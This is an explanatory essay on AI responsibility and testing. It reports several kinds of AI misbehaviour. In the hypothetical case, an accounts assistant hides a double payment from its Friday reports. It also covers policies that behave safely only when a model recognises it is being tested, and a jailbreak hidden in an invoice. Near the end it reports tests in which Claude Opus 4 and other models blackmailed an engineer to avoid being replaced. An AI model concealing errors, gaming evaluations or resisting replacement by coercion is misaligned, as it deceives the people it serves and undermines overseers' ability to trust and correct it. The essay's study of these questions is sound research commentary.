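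Keshet's evidence about the computation is largely that training teaches models to predict text. But a process that selects for one thing can also produce others. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and it also produced people who care about keeping promises. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate replies and training strengthens the ones that score well, so predicting human text is only part of how they learn. This doesn't prove that a model understands reasons, but it leaves the question more open than Keshet allows.

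The blogger timfduffy reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, arguing that models respond to good arguments and that their actions depend on weights, context and randomness much as human actions depend on genes, environment and randomness. Keshet does not object to actions having causes, but denies that a model swayed by an argument has recognised a reason, since it may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, and a model shown both statements will often offer a reconciliation. Keshet would regard that as more simulated reasoning, so it is hard to see what a model could do that would count against Keshet's view.

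On this view, neither an undisplayed disposition nor an act can make an AI system blameworthy. The printing firm's assistant is no more to blame than the director's, though the owner can still call its report false. Keshet ties a person's responsibility to actions that express a commitment, so a person would normally have to act to be blameworthy.

### Abilities that need practice

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, take the intermediate position that future AI systems might become responsible agents. Following Gilbert Ryle, they distinguish dispositions like fragility, which an object has just because of its structure, from abilities that an agent acquires by practice. Some of these abilities are habits, such as reciting the alphabet, which people perform much the same way each time. Others are skills, such as driving, which people adapt to new conditions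 by noticing and correcting what is going wrong.

People have to display an ability, at least clumsily, to acquire it, and they have to keep practicing to retain it. A dog that nobody tells to sit will eventually lose the ability to sit on command. So Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that the abilities of people and animals depend on display in a way that fragility doesn't. This resembles Alvarez's thesis of Dependence, but they think practice creates and maintains the ability, while Alvarez thinks display is part of having a trait.

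They compare an old-fashioned chess program, which follows rules that programmers wrote, with a system that learns by reinforcement. The chess program can lose to the same strategy repeatedly without adapting, and its dispositions are like the fragility of a glass. The learning system has to practise a task to get better at it, so its abilities are more like an agent's. But they don't fade without practice as a person's do, and engineers can copy them whole into another system. The copy then has an ability it has never displayed, although the original had to practise to acquire it.

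A tendency to hide losses might have a similar history. Perhaps the model wrote thousands of practice reports during training, and the tidiest ones scored best even when they left out errors. In that case it learned the tendency by leaving out errors, and has already displayed it, though never to a customer. Or perhaps it picked up the tendency from text about embarrassed employees and never acted on it in training. The director couldn't tell which had happened from eight months of reports without a loss.

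Kasirzadeh and McGeer think responsibility involves being able to regulate one's own behaviour. A skilled person sees a past mistake as a reason to act differently and can explain what went wrong. They leave open whether AI systems will respond to reasons in this way, though they think the difference is plausibly one of degree. Responding to moral reasons would be a further step. They suggest that if a system could do that, one purpose of holding it to account might be to give it corrective feedback, which wouldn't require it to suffer.

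This emphasis on self-correction suggests that a tendency the system has never shown would not be enough for blame. The director's assistant has never hidden a loss, so it hasn't ignored any criticism for doing so. The case for blame would be stronger if an assistant hid a loss, understood why that was wrong and then hid another.

### Model, instance or character

Even if the printing firm's owner is right to blame "the assistant", it isn't clear what she is blaming. It could be the model, which also serves the finance director and thousands of others. It could be the instance that wrote Friday's report, or the courteous bookkeeper character.

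The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the bookkeeper is an illusion. Each step in a conversation runs separately, so a data centre in Vancouver might handle one step and a data centre in Virginia the next. Many models also send different queries through different parts of the network. Only the text of the conversation connects the steps. Birch allows that a single step might involve momentary mental states, but he denies that anyone is present throughout the conversation. If he is right, nothing with a mind lasted from Friday's report to the owner's angry message months later.

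In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) disagree with Birch about where the character exists. They think it exists in the conversation between the user and the model, so a change of data centre needn't interrupt it. Their example is the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory that something has mental states if attributing them is the best way to predict what it does. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. Attributing wishes to Wilson doesn't help predict where the ball will roll. If another castaway joined Chuck, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted. By contrast, a language model's character replies to users, so two users with the same wrong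 idea about it would get the same correction.

An obvious objection is that the model may only be playing the character. Keeling and Street discuss a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which a player named Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen. We can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen, but attributing them to Roberta works at least as well and also lets us predict what happens when she steps out of the role. So there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind. If a model were like Roberta, it would make more sense to blame the model than the bookkeeper. Keeling and Street deny that the model is like Roberta, because they find no unified psychology in it apart from its characters.

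They claim only that their view is plausible if something like Dennett's theory is true, and they don't claim that characters are conscious. Even if they are right, being predictable in terms of beliefs and desires may not be enough to make a system blameworthy. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to assume that it wants to win, but few people would blame it for checkmating them.

Keeling and Street call characters that a model could produce but never has "merely potential" minds, since a character exists only once its dispositions show in a conversation. A page of instructions would turn the accounts assistant into a writer of threatening letters, but on this view nobody can blame that writer if the instructions have never been given. The bookkeeper does exist, but it is harder to say whether it already tends to hide losses. Someone who considers it honest and someone who thinks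 it would hide a large loss will predict the same reports as long as no loss occurs. If attributions of mental states need only predict conversations that take place, there is no reason yet to attribute the tendency to the bookkeeper, but if they must also predict its behaviour in new circumstances, it may already have the tendency.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses another possibility, the model-persona view, which holds that the mind is a persona the model sustains across many instances, because that is where lasting character traits are found. Such a mind would have many independent branches, which could hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. The paper suggests that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

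### One concealment and two assistants

Suppose the finance director's assistant has the same weights and instructions as the printing firm's. The printing firm's assistant has hidden a £40,000 loss, and the director's has never had a loss to hide.

When a glass breaks, it shows only its own fragility, even if an identical glass is standing next to it. The assistants are less separate than two glasses, because the same computers might use one stored copy of the weights to process a step for the printing firm and, a moment later, a step for the director. In this they are more like two orchestras playing from the same printed score. If the score has a wrong note on page 40, an audience in Leeds may hear it while the orchestra in Bristol is still on page 10. The Leeds performance has revealed a fault in the score that both orchestras use, but the Bristol orchestra hasn't played a wrong note.

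Likewise, the concealment at the printing firm displays a disposition of the model. The director's assistant runs on the same model, so it has that disposition too, but it hasn't displayed it. If the firms' instructions differed, it would be less certain that the director's assistant shares the disposition. For example, an instruction to keep the printing firm's owner cheerful might have produced a concealment that wouldn't happen at the director's company.

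The director now has a strong reason to distrust her own assistant. Suppose she had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was a concealer, which hides 60 per cent of its losses, and a 90 per cent chance that it was honest and accidentally left out 1 per cent. Then she hears that the printing firm's assistant has left out the only loss it ever had. The chance that the model is a concealer becomes

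(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87

and the chance that her assistant would leave out a loss rises from about 7 per cent to about 52 per cent. She has as much reason as the printing firm's owner to take the ledger away.

Blame for the missing £40,000 doesn't carry over so easily. Suppose the printing firm copies the assistant's session on Thursday night, including everything in its context, and the two copies then work separately. On Friday one copy comes across the double payment and hides it, while the second never has a loss to hide. The copies were exactly alike on Thursday, but the second has hidden nothing. Blaming it equally would mean blaming it for what it would have done, as Zimmerman blames the judge who never gets an offer.

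Now suppose the firm makes the copy on Saturday instead. Both sessions have the concealment in their history, and the owner could ask either of them to account for it. If the original session was blameworthy, it is hard to see why only one successor should be. So blame for an act seems to require some continuity with whatever did it, while a shared disposition is enough for distrust.

Birch's comparison helps explain why. He likens a conversation that passes between machines to a patient whose new doctor has only the old doctor's notes. Keeling and Street reply that if the new doctor had the old one's memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous. The Saturday copy is like the doctor in their reply. The finance director's assistant has the same dispositions as the printing firm's, but none of the relevant history.

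The blogger timfduffy also leans towards holding the instance responsible, and compares instances to versions of one person in different branches of a branching universe. He thinks responsibility carries over between very similar branches but not between branches that split long ago. The Thursday copy would then share the blame, because it split off only a day before the concealment. This seems too harsh, because the split still came before anything blameworthy had happened.

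On the model-persona view, both assistants may be branches of one mind, and that mind hid the money. The director could then hold the concealment against the mind she works with, as a woman might hold her husband's fraud at the office against him. But the husband can remember the fraud and answer for it, while the branch that works for the director can do neither unless somebody tells it what happened.

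An instance lasts only as long as its session, so if it is the instance that deserves the blame, it may no longer exist when anyone complains. People do blame the dead, as Altehenger and Menges point out. But to make future reports more honest, the vendor would probably have to retrain the model, which would also change instances that have hidden nothing. This is unobjectionable if retraining is a repair, but if it were a punishment, it would also fall on instances that had done nothing wrong.

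Blaming the character is also difficult. Keeling and Street suggest that a sudden jailbreak (an input designed to get round a model's restrictions) may replace the old character with a new one. If a dishonest supplier hid a jailbreak in an invoice and the assistant then emptied the bank account, the courteous bookkeeper character might have had no part in it, and the supplier would be a much better target for blame.

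### The vendor's decision to release

People can blame the vendor without settling whether an AI system can be blamed. Suppose the vendor ran the assistant a thousand times in a simulated company before the launch, and it hid the loss in 600 runs. The product manager read the results, decided a fix would take too long, and released the assistant without telling customers. No customer had yet seen the tendency, but the product manager actually made a decision, so blaming her doesn't depend on what she would have done.

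Writers who disagree about blaming machines can still agree on holding the people and companies behind them responsible. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't be responsible in the traditional sense, and thinks the people and agendas behind them matter more. Altehenger and Menges accept that people should sometimes blame only the designer or the company, even when blaming the system would also make sense. timfduffy thinks models can deserve blame, but would generally place legal accountability on the developer, the company running the model or the user.

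Some philosophers worry that AI creates responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and nobody is morally responsible. They worry because responsibility seems to require control and knowledge, and the most capable systems are often the hardest to control and understand. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap. Even if such gaps exist, the product manager knew about the tendency and could have delayed the launch.

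Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that being responsible for designing a system, or for putting it in charge of something, isn't the same as being directly responsible for its choices. The product manager was at fault for exposing customers to a serious risk without telling them, like a manufacturer that knowingly sells cars with bad brakes, but she didn't falsify the printing firm's books.

She was also deciding for many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use the assistant, each pays 1,600 invoices in eight months, and one invoice in every 1,000 gets paid twice. If the assistant hides losses as often as it did in the tests, the expected number of hidden losses is

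1,000 × 1,600 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 960

but each firm still has about a 38 per cent chance of having none. The finance director might therefore never see her assistant hide anything, while the product manager could be practically certain that some customers' assistants would.

Even if banks had started blocking double payments a week after the launch and no customer had lost money, the product manager would have taken the same risk. People might blame her less because the release caused no harm, but they could still blame her for it.

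If she had published the test results and advised customers to check their ledgers every week, she would deserve much less blame. An owner who read the warning and ignored it would bear some responsibility for the loss. But a vendor shouldn't escape blame by refusing to test its product. If only vendors that knew about a bad tendency were to blame, the safest policy would be not to look for one. A company that sells software to handle other people's money has good reason to find out what the software does after a mistake.

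## What do clean test results show about behaviour nobody has seen?

Suppose the vendor of the accounts assistant builds 10,000 simulated companies before the launch. In each one, the vendor lets the assistant pay an invoice twice and then reads the Friday report. Every report mentions the loss. If tests count as displays, the assistant has displayed honest reporting 10,000 times and has never displayed concealment. It might still occasionally hide a loss, and the vendor wants to know how often that could happen.

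### How much a clean record rules out

If the assistant hides each loss with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is therefore very unlikely if p is large. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound is 3 in 10,000. If the assistant's customers later have ten million losses in total, the tests are compatible with 3,000 of them being hidden.

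The bound means that if the true rate were any higher than 3 in 10,000, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. Nor does it mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3 in 10,000, since that chance also depends on what the vendor had reason to believe before testing. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

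Only occasions when the assistant could have shown the behaviour count towards n. The finance director's assistant has had no losses in eight months, so n is zero for hiding losses, and its 35 or so clean Friday reports set no bound on how often it would hide one. The forty small mistakes it admitted don't set a bound on hiding small mistakes either, unless somebody also looked for mistakes it didn't admit. The vendor doesn't have this problem, because it arranged every double payment itself and knows what each report should contain.

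The vendor still has to notice a concealment when it happens. Reading 10,000 reports by hand is slow, so testers usually have another language model judge them. If that model misses one concealment in five, the upper bound on the concealment rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to nearly 4 in 10,000.

### Tests that resemble use

The bound applies only to situations that arise in the same way as the tests. If the vendor runs one description of a double payment 10,000 times, it learns a great deal about how the system handles that description but may learn little about how it handles others.

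Small changes of wording can make a model much more likely to comply with a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 such requests 25 times, in ways not meant to trick the models being tested, and estimated how likely several small models were to comply. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance rose to 45 per cent for the most effective rewording, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently".

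Trying each situation only once is no better. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. It gave harmful help with 1.6 per cent of them when they took a single reply to each, choosing the most probable token at every step. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it helped at least once with 74 per cent. The vendor therefore needs to test many different double payments and find out how likely concealment is in each, even where a few runs would all look honest.

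### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

A vendor can't run as many tests as its customers will have losses, but the tests may provide more information than a count of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define an input's elicitation probability as the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it receives that input. Two inputs can both produce clean replies even if the chance of a bad reply is 1 in 1,000 for one and 1 in a trillion for the other. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high those probabilities will be.

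They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of inputs increases. If Q(n) is the level that only one input in n exceeds, then roughly

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the vendor tries 1,000 different double payments. The riskiest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a concealment, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the level is 10⁻⁴ for one input in 100 and 10⁻³ for one in 1,000, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when n grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that pace, it will be −2.25 for one input in 10,000 and about −1.7 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 real double payments will have about a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a concealment, even though the vendor may not have seen a single one.

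Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples, mostly using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Over all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

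Jones and colleagues also ran a test closer to the accounts assistant's situation. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases where forecasts are most useful, when no instructions in the smaller sample had made the bad answer the likelier one. They point out that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

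The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source, so a forecast from 1,000 tidy simulated ledgers applies to 100,000 ledgers of the same kind, but not necessarily to real ones. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much.

### Measuring a tendency the model has not shown

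To make a forecast, the vendor has to know the elicitation probabilities, and small ones are hard to measure by counting. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick but misses every other way of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues solve it with a statistical method called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal values as it runs, collect replies from that version, and then correct for the change. If p(y) is the probability that the original model would write reply y, and q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version would, then each harmful reply counts as p(y)/q(y) of a failure, and the estimate is the average over all k replies:

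estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the harmful replies

Suppose the vendor makes a dishonest version of the accounts assistant and collects 500 reports from it, of which 100 hide the loss. Suppose the dishonest version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of those 100. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a concealment, so the estimated concealment rate for the original is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. Counting concealments by the original directly would take tens of thousands of runs to give a usable figure. In the experiments, this method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

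The alteration might act as a fink and create the tendency, but the correction gives little weight to a concealment that only the altered assistant would write, because its p(y) is tiny. The result is the original's own probability of writing those reports, which the vendor can calculate from the weights even if the original has never written one in use or in any test. This makes Independence hard to deny for a language model, at least in the thin sense of "disposition".

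The number can still be wrong. If the dishonest version always books the second payment under sundry costs, while the original would be more likely to leave it out of the report, the sample may contain none of those omissions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can make the estimate collapse even when the altered model fails very often. Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only where failures were common enough to turn up in 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too rare to confirm by counting. The method also requires access to the weights, which the vendor may have but the finance director doesn't.

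Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not an altered one. While the model generates replies, they repeatedly shift sampling towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare outcome. For the accounts assistant, that might mean generating many continuations of a report that has begun to describe the week as uneventful.

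Rare inputs are a harder problem than rare replies. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often very small models would produce a particular token across a range of inputs, when the true rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A vendor could easily take that zero as good news when the search had failed. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but a rival that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Someone auditing software that handles other people's money would probably prefer to overestimate.

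### Placing a propensity on a scale

Estimates like these concern one behaviour at a time. But researchers who measure propensities hope to use a system's answers to one set of questions to predict how it will behave on others.

Tests of ability usually assume that more is better, since a stronger mathematician is never less likely to solve an equation. Propensities are different. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. So each question has a band of suitable propensities, with a lower end l and an upper end u, and a system does best when its own propensity θ lies inside the band:

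P(success) = σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ)) / σ(sr)²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and r is half the width of the band. The first factor lowers the probability when there is too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when there is too much. Dividing by σ(sr)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The steepness s is a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a basic slope. It increases as the band narrows, which keeps the probability close to one half at the ends even when the band is narrow.

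For a band from −2 to 4 with a basic slope of 1, r is 3 and s is about 1.40. A system with a propensity of 1 is in the middle of the band and succeeds with probability 1. For a system at −1.5, just inside the lower end, the first factor is σ(0.70), or about 0.67, the second is almost 1, and the divisor is about 0.97. Its probability of success is therefore about 0.69. At −2, the probability is about 0.52. To measure a system, researchers give it many questions with known bands and find the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

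The study measured twelve language models on four propensities, with about 250 multiple-choice questions for each. The questions were easy, so that failures would reflect the propensity and not a lack of ability. Each model was run with no special instructions and with seven graded sets of instructions, from strongly biased one way to strongly biased the other. In most cases the measured propensity correlated with the instructions at 0.9 or more, though a few models hardly responded to instructions about introversion. The models also differed from one another without special instructions. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 for risk, close to the reckless end of the scale.

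The study then trained a program to predict which questions each model would get right. One version used ratings of the 18 abilities a question might demand, and others also used ratings of the propensities it called for. On 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, adding the propensity ratings usually improved the predictions a little. The score was the chance that the program would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. For models with neutral instructions, the average score rose from 0.673 to 0.693. On six existing benchmarks, the average score rose by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on, and by almost nothing when it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks.

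These gains are modest, though it is encouraging that they were larger on unfamiliar benchmarks. The measurements closely matched the instructions, but prompting had produced most of the propensities being measured. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a propensity nobody had put there. A single value of θ also wouldn't describe an assistant that hides 60 per cent of its losses when alone and 2 per cent in front of an auditor, and the study itself suggests that a system's propensity might need two numbers. *EigenBench* has a similar limitation by design, since its scores average over scenarios, and a failure in one scenario in a thousand would barely change them.

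In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, conformity and Machiavellianism, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. A language model wrote the 8,376 questions. To check them, the researchers had another language model judge each question's band without seeing the intended one. On a seven-level scale, the two bands matched exactly 30.5 per cent of the time, and both ends were within one level of each other 83.2 per cent of the time. This shows that the questions are fairly consistent with the written definitions behind them. Romero and colleagues say there is no ground truth about the right bands, and they don't use the questions to measure any AI system. None of the 28 propensities is honesty, so the finance director would have to wait for another set of questions or use a related propensity.

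### A policy that is safe only during tests

All these methods assume that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what follows if it may not. In this argument, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose one policy always reports losses, and another hides them unless something in the input suggests a test. Both give the same probabilities for every possible set of test results, so no test result can favour one over the other.

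The proof takes only a few lines because its conclusion follows almost directly from three assumptions. The first is that testing is finite and covers only some of the situations a system could meet. The second is that the system's policy can depend on cues that distinguish tests from use, which Santos-Grueiro calls evaluation awareness. The third is that there are two policies that match in every tested situation but differ somewhere else. A crude association with the format of the input is enough for the second assumption, even if the system doesn't understand that it is in a test or intend to deceive anyone.

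In a simulated example, an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. In testing, a robust agent failed in 0.009 per cent of episodes, and an agent that takes short cuts when guardrails are scarce failed in 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the short-cut agent 48 per cent.

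Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to test whether real models can learn such policies, since the argument would matter less if they couldn't. The model learned to output a label for refusing when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a label for complying when told that it was deployed. It chose the right label every time on new requests. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the statements about evaluation and deployment, it chose the right label in only 15.9 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label.

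This shows that such a policy is easy to create on purpose, with about 1,500 examples. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, because this training rewarded the switch directly. That weakens Santos-Grueiro's use of the result as evidence that a natural preference for simple policies won't protect against such switches. The failure with reworded announcements suggests that a crude switch may behave oddly enough for testers to notice.

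Every laboratory test of a type of glass fits the hypothesis that the glass is fragile only in laboratories. Engineers ignore that hypothesis because nothing could plausibly make glass behave that way, but training could plausibly make a language model behave differently in tests. If the vendor's training punished concealment only in simulated companies that all looked alike, an assistant that reported losses only in companies like those would have scored as well as one that reported them everywhere. How seriously to take the possibility that the assistant learned the narrower policy depends on how it was developed and how well it can tell tests from use. Researchers can measure that ability.

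Santos-Grueiro's argument concerns only what outward behaviour can show. Tests can still expose a system that fails them, and the argument doesn't imply that a system that passes is deceiving anyone. Santos-Grueiro suggests that evidence from inside a model might separate policies that testing can't, but doesn't claim that current methods are good enough to do this.

### Passing tests by recognising them

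Suppose the finance director starts out 80 per cent confident that the assistant reports every loss. She gives an 18 per cent chance to its being an ordinary concealer, which hides 60 per cent of its losses anywhere, and a 2 per cent chance to its being a selective concealer, which does the same in real use but never in a test. An ordinary concealer has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through ten tests without hiding anything. So after ten clean tests she can almost forget about it, and her confidence that the assistant is honest rises to

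0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 0.976

The chance that it is a selective concealer has also risen, from 2 per cent to 2.4 per cent. The vendor's other 9,990 tests don't change either figure. If a selective concealer hides 60 per cent of real losses, the overall chance that the system hides any given loss from her is about 1.5 per cent, nearly fifty times the bound of 3 in 10,000 that the vendor calculated.

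The selective concealer in this example never mistakes a test for real use, which is a demanding assumption. Suppose it sometimes does, and then hides 60 per cent of the losses, as it does in real use. To have even a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests, it could make that mistake in no more than about 1 test in 2,000. So passing a large number of tests is evidence against a selective concealer that is good, but not nearly perfect, at recognising tests.

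Santos-Grueiro derives such a limit from information theory. If tests and real cases are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the available cues carry about whether the system is in a test. If the cues let the assistant guess correctly 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. An assistant that hid a loss whenever the cues pointed to real use would hide 55 per cent of real losses but also 45 per cent of simulated ones, so the vendor would catch it within a few tests.

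A system that concealed losses cautiously would be harder to catch, because it might hide one only when it saw something that no simulated company contained, such as years of untidy correspondence with suppliers. More tests of the same sort wouldn't help the vendor catch it, but more realistic ones would. The vendor could copy real ledgers, with their owners' permission, and add only a double payment.

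### What the tests are worth to the finance director

On Simion and Kelp's account, a large part of the trustworthiness the director is looking for is a low probability of hiding losses. The vendor's tests are direct evidence of that, but not of the goodwill that Baier requires. How much the director should rely on the tests depends on whether the system might be a selective concealer.

At her company's rate of one double payment per 1,000 invoices, she can expect 1.6 in the next eight months. One £200 check of the ledger at the end of that period pays for itself only if the chance that the assistant will hide a loss during it is above 0.5 per cent. If she accepts the vendor's bound, that chance is at most about 0.05 per cent, so she could skip the check. But if there is a 2.4 per cent chance that the assistant is a selective concealer, which would have about a 62 per cent chance of hiding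 at least one loss in that time, the overall chance is about 1.5 per cent. That is three times the threshold, so she should order the check.

She can't learn from the vendor's tests whether 2 per cent was a sensible starting figure. She would learn more from real losses. If the assistant reported three, and a check of the ledger found no others, the chance that it is a selective concealer would fall from 2.4 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

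## Does misconduct in a test count against a system that has behaved well in use?

Suppose the vendor copies 1,000 real ledgers, adds a double payment to each, and finds that the assistant omits the loss from 600 of its Friday reports. The finance director has seen nothing wrong in eight months, so she wonders whether these results should worry her.

The assistant has now displayed a tendency to hide losses, at least in tests, just as a glass that breaks in a laboratory has manifested its fragility. People can still dispute whether the disposition the assistant displayed is the same one that would operate in the director's office.

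A man who charges at a row of paintball guns probably hasn't shown courage, because he knows the pellets won't kill him. This problem hardly arises when testing whether glass is fragile, since a blow in a laboratory is much like any other blow. But a language model's response can depend on anything in its input, so a simulated loss may be a different stimulus condition from a real one even if the two ledgers look almost the same.

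The director's clean record doesn't help, because her assistant has had no loss to hide. Suppose instead that it had caused 20 losses and reported them all. If it hid 60 per cent of losses in real use, as it does in the tests, the chance of such a record would be

0.4²⁰ ≈ 0.00000001

or about 1 in 90 million. Something about the tests would then have to explain most of the concealment. The director would still want to know what it was, in case it turned up in her office one day. But good behaviour in use can outweigh a bad test result only if the system has had opportunities to behave badly.

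### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known tests of this kind come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2025 it described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could read emails implying that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reports that Claude attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails stated that the new model shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't.

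Anthropic then tested models from several companies in similar scenarios to study what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative while doing a job. In June, Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The similar rates suggest that the behaviour isn't peculiar to one company's training.

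In another version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If the blackmail had been a performance for the testers, it should have been more common when the model said it was being tested. The result suggests that tests can make a model look better than it is, because the model behaves better when it recognises them.

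However, this comparison can't show whether believing the situation was real made the model more likely to blackmail, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote rather than at random. A run that was already heading towards a dramatic story might have been more likely to include both the claim that everything was real and the blackmail. To isolate the effect of the belief, testers would have to vary the signs that the scenario is a test and keep everything else the same.

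### Whether a contrived scenario counts

An obvious objection is that nothing like the test happens in ordinary offices. Fortune (2025), reporting on the original test in May, called it "fictional and highly contrived", but said it still showed something about how the model behaves when its survival is at stake. Anthropic reported that Claude generally prefers ethical ways of preserving itself, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The testers deliberately left it no real options except to accept replacement or try blackmail.

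The testers didn't force Claude to resort to blackmail, because accepting replacement was a perfectly good option. Similarly, an employee who learns that she is about to lose her job, and whose appeals would fail, isn't forced to blackmail her manager.

The objection is more convincing if it is about the cues in the scenario. A reader who finds an affair and a threat of dismissal in the same few emails can guess that blackmail comes next. A language model has learned from many stories and may continue this one in the obvious way. The testers could check this by burying the affair among several hundred dull emails about parking and invoices. If the blackmail rate then fell to almost nothing, the scenario's resemblance to a thriller would explain much of the original result.

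The objection that the test situation is rare is weaker, because a widely used model will encounter some rare situations. But a 96 per cent rate of misconduct in one rare situation doesn't show how often the model would misbehave at work. The finance director can't infer much about losses from it either, because a model that would blackmail someone to avoid replacement might still report every double payment.

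### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can be hardly better than chance on another.

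A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. A model that was guessing would get 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

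These models are good but far from perfect at recognising tests, and they also mistake real use for tests. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge whether real coding conversations were tests. The average score was 0.41 when Claude Opus had written the replies, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. A system that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might therefore behave well in much of its real work too.

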